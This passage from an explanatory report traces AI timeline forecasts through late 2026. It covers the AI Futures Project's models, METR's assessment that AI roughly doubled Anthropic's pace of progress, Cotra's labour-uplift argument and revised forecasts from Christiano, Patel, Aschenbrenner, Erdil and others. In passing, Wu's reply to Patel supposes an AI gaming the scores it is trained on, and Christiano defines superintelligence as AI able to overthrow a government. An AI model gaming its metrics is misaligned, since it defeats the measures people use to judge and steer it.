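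The agreement between the three methods deserves only modest weight. The same person chose the inputs for all of them, and the group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. The methods each estimate how much effective compute AC needs, but they also share one projection of when that compute will arrive, so an error in the projection would move all three dates together.

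The forecasters disagreed less about how soon AC could arrive than about how long it might take. These are the dates by which each gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's run of the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. He worried that AI's judgement and honesty might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit coding uplift. However, early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research put the AI model Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. The evaluation also led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. It covered problems with checkable answers, though, which Greenblatt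 had found AI to be unusually good at.

One correction made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the earlier model, a better algorithm improved AI immediately, but a company first has to train a new model with it. Including the training time slowed the takeoff somewhat in both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues replaced that forecast less than three months later.

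### Forecasting only the case without a slowdown

The August update also clarified that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group's supporting documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. The members edited the documents because they decided that a forecast of what the technology allows was more informative than one that also guessed at the chance of every possible slowdown.

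The new condition makes the new medians harder to compare with older ones, because the update gives no figure for how far the condition alone moved them. It also makes the forecast harder to score. If governments restrict AI and AC has not arrived by 2031, Kokotajlo could still have been right about what was technically feasible.

Greenblatt used a slightly different condition. His dates allowed for ordinary regulation but mostly excluded aggressive government action against AI, and he wondered whether that exclusion was a mistake.

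### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

The AI Futures Project and most other forecasters had expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months.

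| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
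| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two test scores were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. Forecasters did even worse on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one of those by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

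Todd traced his errors on benchmarks to two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older, slower trend, but the faster trend continued. Kokotajlo and Lifland made much the same correction when they shortened their doubling times in April. Todd's second mistake was to misread low scores. Benchmark scores follow a kind of curve on which going from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores almost nothing can be only a few years from being solved.

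Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the group's own grade of 70–90%, which means that events moved more slowly than in the scenario. Some other forecasts were also too high. Respondents to a survey that AI Futures Project cites expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Todd thought his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 might also be too high.

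Forecasters underestimated AI progress most on mathematics and programming problems, whose answers are comparatively easy to check. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026.

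## November 2026: the METR assessment and the return to 2027

The August forecasts depended heavily on how much AI was speeding up work inside the leading AI companies, and the AI Futures Project had little evidence of this except reports from those companies' staff. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside estimate. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Five days later, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project predicted that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

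### What METR could see and publish

A small METR team studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, figures on computing power and staffing, and the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The team did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to.

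METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

Anthropic, however, could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether a conclusion depended on it. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

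### How much faster

Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to an online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a speed-up, an analyst plots the scores against time, fits two straight lines that meet at some date, and divides the slope of the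 second by the slope of the first.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Based on the public analysis alone, Anthropic could have sped up by a tenth or almost tripled its pace. METR had other reasons to settle on an estimate of two, but most of them are redacted.

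Outsiders had lacked data on the unreleased models. A graph of released models alone could show a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the newer internal models make that reading hard to sustain ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Those models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. But a combination of a jump and a faster rate is still possible. The pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the points well.

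The comparison also depends on the starting period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when METR's baseline begins. METR was therefore comparing Anthropic's recent progress with a period that was already fast for the industry. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. This may partly explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR had internal scores only from Anthropic, though, so the industry figure presumably leaves out the other companies' best models.

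### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra pace. That figure is a subjective estimate for the acceleration at that time, not for the extra progress over the whole year.

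Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster the best internal model made their work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

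Anthropic had already come close to reporting a doubling. In its published risk report for August, it said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

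The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses it as a threshold. The company compares its current rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and asks whether automating research could plausibly explain a doubling. On the same day as the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

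METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This may be the most important finding for forecasters, since a doubling that is about to level off has very different consequences from one that is about to become a quadrupling. It is also among the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Outsiders can examine the AECI graph but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI.

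### Cotra's tenfold labour uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers to be about ten times as productive, not just twice. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The argument has three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from chips, the two sources of growth in effective compute. AI researchers directly improve only the algorithms, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for all of the extra progress. If each source used to supply one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, triple their old rate. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of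 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

This step also assumes that the same growth in effective compute always produces the same number of points on the capabilities index. If it now produces more points than it used to, for example because companies train more on tasks like those in benchmarks, then algorithmic progress has sped up by less than estimated.

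The second step separates labour from experiments, which also need chips. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, and assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½

If experiment compute stays on its old path, the labour required rises with the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. A speedup of 2 to 3 times, Cotra's range, therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

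The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast for six months, researchers use up ideas that would once have lasted 15 months, and the remaining ones take more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips offset this difficulty well enough to keep progress steady. Because Anthropic's human staff is still growing at roughly its old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing to sustain the faster pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months of this, but stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

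The result is sensitive to the starting figure and the exponent on labour. This table applies the first two steps, assuming algorithms previously supplied half of all progress. It omits the correction for harder ideas, which would raise every number in the last three columns.

| AI's effect on overall progress | Effect on algorithmic progress | Labour uplift with an exponent of ⅔ | With ½ | With ⅓ |
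|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 11 | 25 | 125 |

The general point holds under any of these choices, because the labour uplift is always larger than the speed-up in overall progress. The figure of 10 is much less certain. Cotra notes that it is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported, but the inputs are so uncertain that the calculation could have matched many different poll results. METR had also already found such self-reports unreliable in its 2025 trial.

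If Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments, they would need less help from AI to achieve the same speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks experiment compute is a likely cause of the speed-up. In Cotra's formula, doubling the chips for experiments, on top of their usual growth, would halve the required labour uplift.

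In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, had made an estimate from different evidence, Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research. But assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, all of Kwa's economic models gave an uplift to researchers from coding agents of more than 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. An uplift of 10 in October is compatible with that lower limit but far above it.

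Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This is more useful than giving each researcher nine assistants, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done. If better AI keeps increasing the uplift, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra still considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the factor-of-two threshold in its policy. In its filing to go public, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

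### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Lifland and colleagues published their update on 10 November. They wrote it quickly because they thought it was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

They first estimated that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures lead to about the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, the effect of AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. Starting from a doubling and assuming that the causes multiply gives 2^0.8, also about 1.7. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would put the effect of AI anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6. The 1.7 therefore combines an uncertain measurement with a subjective judgement, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for either.

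The group estimated that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February it had put AI's effect on research at only 17% of the scenario's pace. Part of the reversal must be due to real progress during 2026, and the rest is probably due to poor earlier measurements.

The August model had also assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the earliest dates. His coding estimates help explain the low probability. He had put coding uplift at 2 in August and expected the part above 1 to double every five months, which would bring the uplift to about 2.5 by November. By Cotra's method, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress needs an uplift of nearly 6 across all research labour, and coding is only one part of that labour. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 for the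 year, according to Mowshowitz.

Lifland and colleagues then used six methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | What it relies on | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
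| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | AI can improve itself ever faster without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method extrapolates AI's research taste at the recent rate of progress until it reaches the level required for a SAR. A milestone that was two years away at the old pace is one year away at double the pace, even if nothing speeds up again. The two dates differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

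Extending employees' estimates of their uplift gives the latest date. Those estimates may be too high, which would make the forecast too early, but uplift may also grow faster than exponentially as AI takes over more of the work. The graph of automation levels also comes from Anthropic. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the same data and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

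The method based on ECI points gives December 2027 if employees' reports of past uplift are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, the method gives July 2027, because the whole speed-up must have happened within twelve months, which makes the trend steeper. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which Davidson does not take for granted.

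For the last method, the group kept its August model and input ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Among the remaining simulations, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. In a typical one, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026, and growing automation then sped up progress further. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because most of the remaining simulations had accelerated more steeply than a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November.

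Filtering is a sensible response to surprising evidence if the model's structure is right and only its inputs were wrong. If the structure is wrong, a simulation can match the November evidence for the wrong reasons and then forecast 2027 poorly. A forecaster who had thought 1.7 so unlikely three months earlier should also seriously consider that the new estimate may be too high. Agreement among the methods doesn't do much to rule this out, because most of them rely on METR's estimate, on figures from Anthropic, or on both.

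All the forecasters thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 and called for an industry-wide pause. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

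Forecasting TED-AI requires one more step than forecasting a SAR. In the AI Futures Model, getting from a SAR to TED-AI is a matter of further AI research, so faster research brings both dates forward. As Tadepalli points out, METR studied only the automation of AI research, and its findings cannot show whether an AI that excels at that work would soon master every other field.

### Why the August model missed the speed-up

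Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to becoming an Automated Coder. Their other calculations point to related errors. The filtered simulations match METR's estimate partly because they give AI better research taste than the August forecasts assumed, and the calculation based on ECI points suggests that each point had recently been multiplying uplift by a larger factor.

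Davidson attributes his own surprise mainly to the same part of the feedback loop, where a moderate rise on the capabilities index produced a much larger increase in useful research labour than he expected. He also thinks some of the recent progress came because AI became easier to improve, particularly through reinforcement learning, rather than because companies put more effort into research. The two explanations compete to some extent. If the speed-up happened but AI did not cause it, each unit of research effort must now produce more progress than before.

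Either explanation makes the loop look stronger than forecasters had assumed, but it may still stop accelerating. Davidson says some of the best new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, in which case automated researchers would have to wait for more chips before benefiting from them. He counts METR's failure to find any foreseeable bottleneck as evidence against this.

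## November 2026: how other forecasters responded

Other forecasters published new dates before the end of November in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic and to the AI Futures Project's return to forecasting 2027. Several gave dates years earlier than their previous ones. Even Ege Erdil, the most sceptical of them, now had a median of 2040 for full automation.

| | Earlier forecast | November 2026 forecast |
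|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2023: 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, for AI that could build a Dyson sphere | About one chance in three of superintelligence within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence at least most of a decade away | Superintelligence by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | April 2025: median of 2028 for a superhuman coder | Median of "perhaps" early 2028 for superintelligence |
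| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024: superintelligence in 2028, or 2028–29 on a slower schedule | Superintelligence in 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | – | A bit less than a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2023: median of 40 years for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

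These forecasts are for different milestones. Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI. Christiano means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of controlling it. Christiano and Jurkovic assume that nobody slows development down.

### Christiano, Patel and Jurkovic

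Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. By superintelligence, he meant AI that could overthrow a government. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, and has led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

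In October 2023, on the same podcast, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around a star. His new probability for the next 12 months is about twice what he gave in 2023 for the next seven years. The two milestones are not identical and the new figure leaves out any slowdown, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large change.

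Christiano argues from the feedback loop described earlier, in which automation increases both the quantity and the quality of research labour. He thinks it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano's forecast is also less extreme than its reception suggested. He gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, so he thinks it will more likely take longer. His figure is close to the low end of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028.

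Over about three months, Patel changed his mind about how much AI's missing abilities would delay superintelligence. For a year and a half he had argued that AI is much less useful at work than its test scores suggest because it lacks basic human learning abilities. He still thinks so, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But the missing abilities delay superintelligence much less if AI can do the research needed to supply them. Patel now expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

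AI's progress in mathematics was important in persuading him. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that AI research needs those skills less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand something, whereas AI companies want a training method that works, even if nobody can explain why.

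His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of its central idea. Patel infers that a very persistent system that knew neighbouring fields widely could find many such methods.

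The comparison with mathematics has a weak point. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but testing a new training method may require a large and expensive run. In Greenblatt's trials early in 2026, AI agents did far better at easily checked software engineering than at research.

Cindy Wu replied to Patel on X that before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that tracks real ability and that the AI can't game. Wu thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that AI research already has such scores. The simplest is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Others might be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

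Wu also thought Patel had been too quick to assume that AI would produce its own training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Patel takes this as support because the gains came mostly from filtering data better and generating text artificially, and machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other subjects. But the study covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Wu's objection is strongest for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress and requires someone to build realistic tasks and decide what counts as success.

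Patel also relied on the companies' reports of how much they use AI. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much research results.

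Jurkovic, who co-wrote the April 2025 timelines forecast, gave a median of 2028 for a superhuman coder at the time. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), he suggests that the median for superintelligence is "perhaps" early 2028. He starts from Greenblatt's observation that the AI research speedup METR found at Anthropic does not occur in *AI 2027* until about March 2027. Superintelligence follows nine months later in the story, and applying that gap literally to real events would put it in the summer of 2027. Jurkovic's median is later to allow for errors in METR's report and in models of takeoff.

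The shortcut relies on the scenario being right about what follows such a speed-up, which is the part with the least evidence. On most other measures, events had moved more slowly than in the scenario.

These forecasts were not independent. Patel, Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project all drew on the same METR report, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years", and that Christiano's interview had pushed him further in that direction. Several experts revising their forecasts at once is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because if METR's estimate turns out to be too high, most of them will have been wrong for the same reason.

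### Aschenbrenner's letter

Aschenbrenner kept to the date he had given in 2024, but his letter to investors of 24 November set out a more detailed path to it. 凤凰网's *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix, lists these steps:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development |
| November 2027 | Claude automates 95% of it |
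| End of 2027 | An automated AI researcher better than humans |
| 2028 | Full superintelligence |

In the letter, he concedes that he assumed the curve behind the automation figures and did not fit it to data. The precise months therefore suggest that he knows more than he does.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the current pace has better support. In *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a report for Tencent's technology news service, 晓静 (2026) explains how Aschenbrenner used METR's figures to conclude that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. He also thinks that hardware and algorithms each used to increase effective compute about threefold a year. If hardware keeps its old pace, overall progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before.

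For 2027 he forecasts between two and six years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate, with a median of about three. Continuing at his estimate of today's pace would give one and a half to two years' worth, so his median assumes considerable further acceleration. His evidence is mostly about how much work AI does. At Anthropic, agents work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works. At OpenAI, they work about eight days for each human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. These figures have risen quickly, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's.

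He also has a lot of money invested in the forecast being right. The largest private holding of his fund, also called Situational Awareness, is Anthropic, and the stake has risen almost fifteenfold in value since early 2025. His wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 after borrowing to bet on AI shares, though Dina reports that it was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September.

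The fund's stake in Anthropic is a reason to check Aschenbrenner's figures, and some of them were wrong. According to the Phoenix article, he wrote in the letter that Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash, while the company's filing lists $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. But he forecast superintelligence for 2028 before the fund owned any of Anthropic, so the investment cannot be the original reason for his date. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which will be easy to check. Professional investors generally expected $120–200 billion for Anthropic.

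### Mowshowitz and Erdil

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions but thought some people had gone too far. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 "under 50%", though not far under. If there were no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if one had not arrived by the end of 2028. He worried that others were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot.

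He also thought that many people were correcting an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, so he asked why anyone needed three people from METR to confirm it. Todd's finding that nearly all forecasters had expected too little progress supports the charge that they updated late. But the companies have an interest in appearing to move fast, and earlier self-reports of speed-ups had proved unreliable. The outside estimate gave new information to anyone who had discounted the companies' claims, and it had surprised the AI Futures Project too.

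Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who calls himself a moderate, had explained the companies' alarm differently in September, before METR's report. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that the competitive culture of the leading labs and of San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected. His argument is a good reason to distrust staff surveys and Slack polls, which several of the November forecasts used, but it is a weaker objection to METR's comparison of model scores, which does not depend on how worried anyone is.

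Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees about what a speed-up leads to. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said the main difference between them was how much they believed in a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, the feedback loop produces many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades, even with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Ten years of progress might then happen in six months.

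Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence in this. He gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, which Patel summarized as about 20% before 2029. Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. In his view, this acceleration would fairly quickly eliminate current weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people use.

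METR's report cannot settle this disagreement. Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing while its progress doubled, so the doubling doesn't show what AI can do with a fixed supply. A loop that weakens with each round could also produce a doubling at first. One doubling doesn't show whether the next would take more or less time, which is what the ratio *b* in the AI Futures Model measures. Kokotajlo can reply that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but that covers much less than the many orders of magnitude Erdil has in mind.

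The two men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different. Their median dates differ much more, because Kokotajlo thinks an explosion is more likely than not, which brings his median into the next few years. Erdil gives it a one-in-five chance, so his median depends on how fast AI advances without one. Erdil has also shortened his forecast considerably. His median for full automation is about 23 years earlier than his 2023 median for automating 99% of remote jobs, although the two milestones may not be quite the same.

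His expectations for 2027 are also high by the standards of earlier sceptics. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, by comparison, expects superintelligence that year.

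## What the heads of AI companies predicted, 2024 to 2026

The forecasters gave some weight to what people inside the leading AI companies expected. The heads of those companies also made predictions, usually in essays and interviews, but seldom gave a probability or a calculation. Several were also vague about which milestone they were predicting, so it is hard to tell whether a later statement repeats an earlier forecast or replaces it.

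### Amodei and Anthropic

Dario Amodei avoids the term AGI and instead forecasts "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work on its own for hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, which is why he calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI is harder to achieve than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) because it covers most of science, and it is close to TED-AI.

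| | What Amodei or Anthropic wrote | Arrival this implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| January 2025 | "Most likely" in 2026–2027 | 2026–2027 |
| March 2025 | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Perhaps 1–2 years away, perhaps considerably more | Early 2027 to early 2028, or later |
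| June 2026 | Likely if scaling continues for "a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took the October 2024 wording as an admission that Anthropic's CEO had no clear timeline. The January 2025 prediction was for a slightly different milestone, AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. Lockwood records it in an online collection of such statements.

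The March 2025 prediction became known as Anthropic's official date, but the company worded it in two ways. It wrote "we expect" in a blog post about its recommendations to the White House. In the recommendations themselves, it wrote less confidently that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post also credited the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had called 2026 only a possibility. Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out these differences for Redwood Research, also noted that the same document stated without qualification that powerful AI would be built during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029. He took this to mean a probability of perhaps 80%. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the same view.

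In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, "as I wrote in Machines of Loving Grace". In that earlier essay, from October 2024, he had named 2026, then a little over a year away. Fifteen months later he gave about the same wait, which now meant 2027 or 2028.

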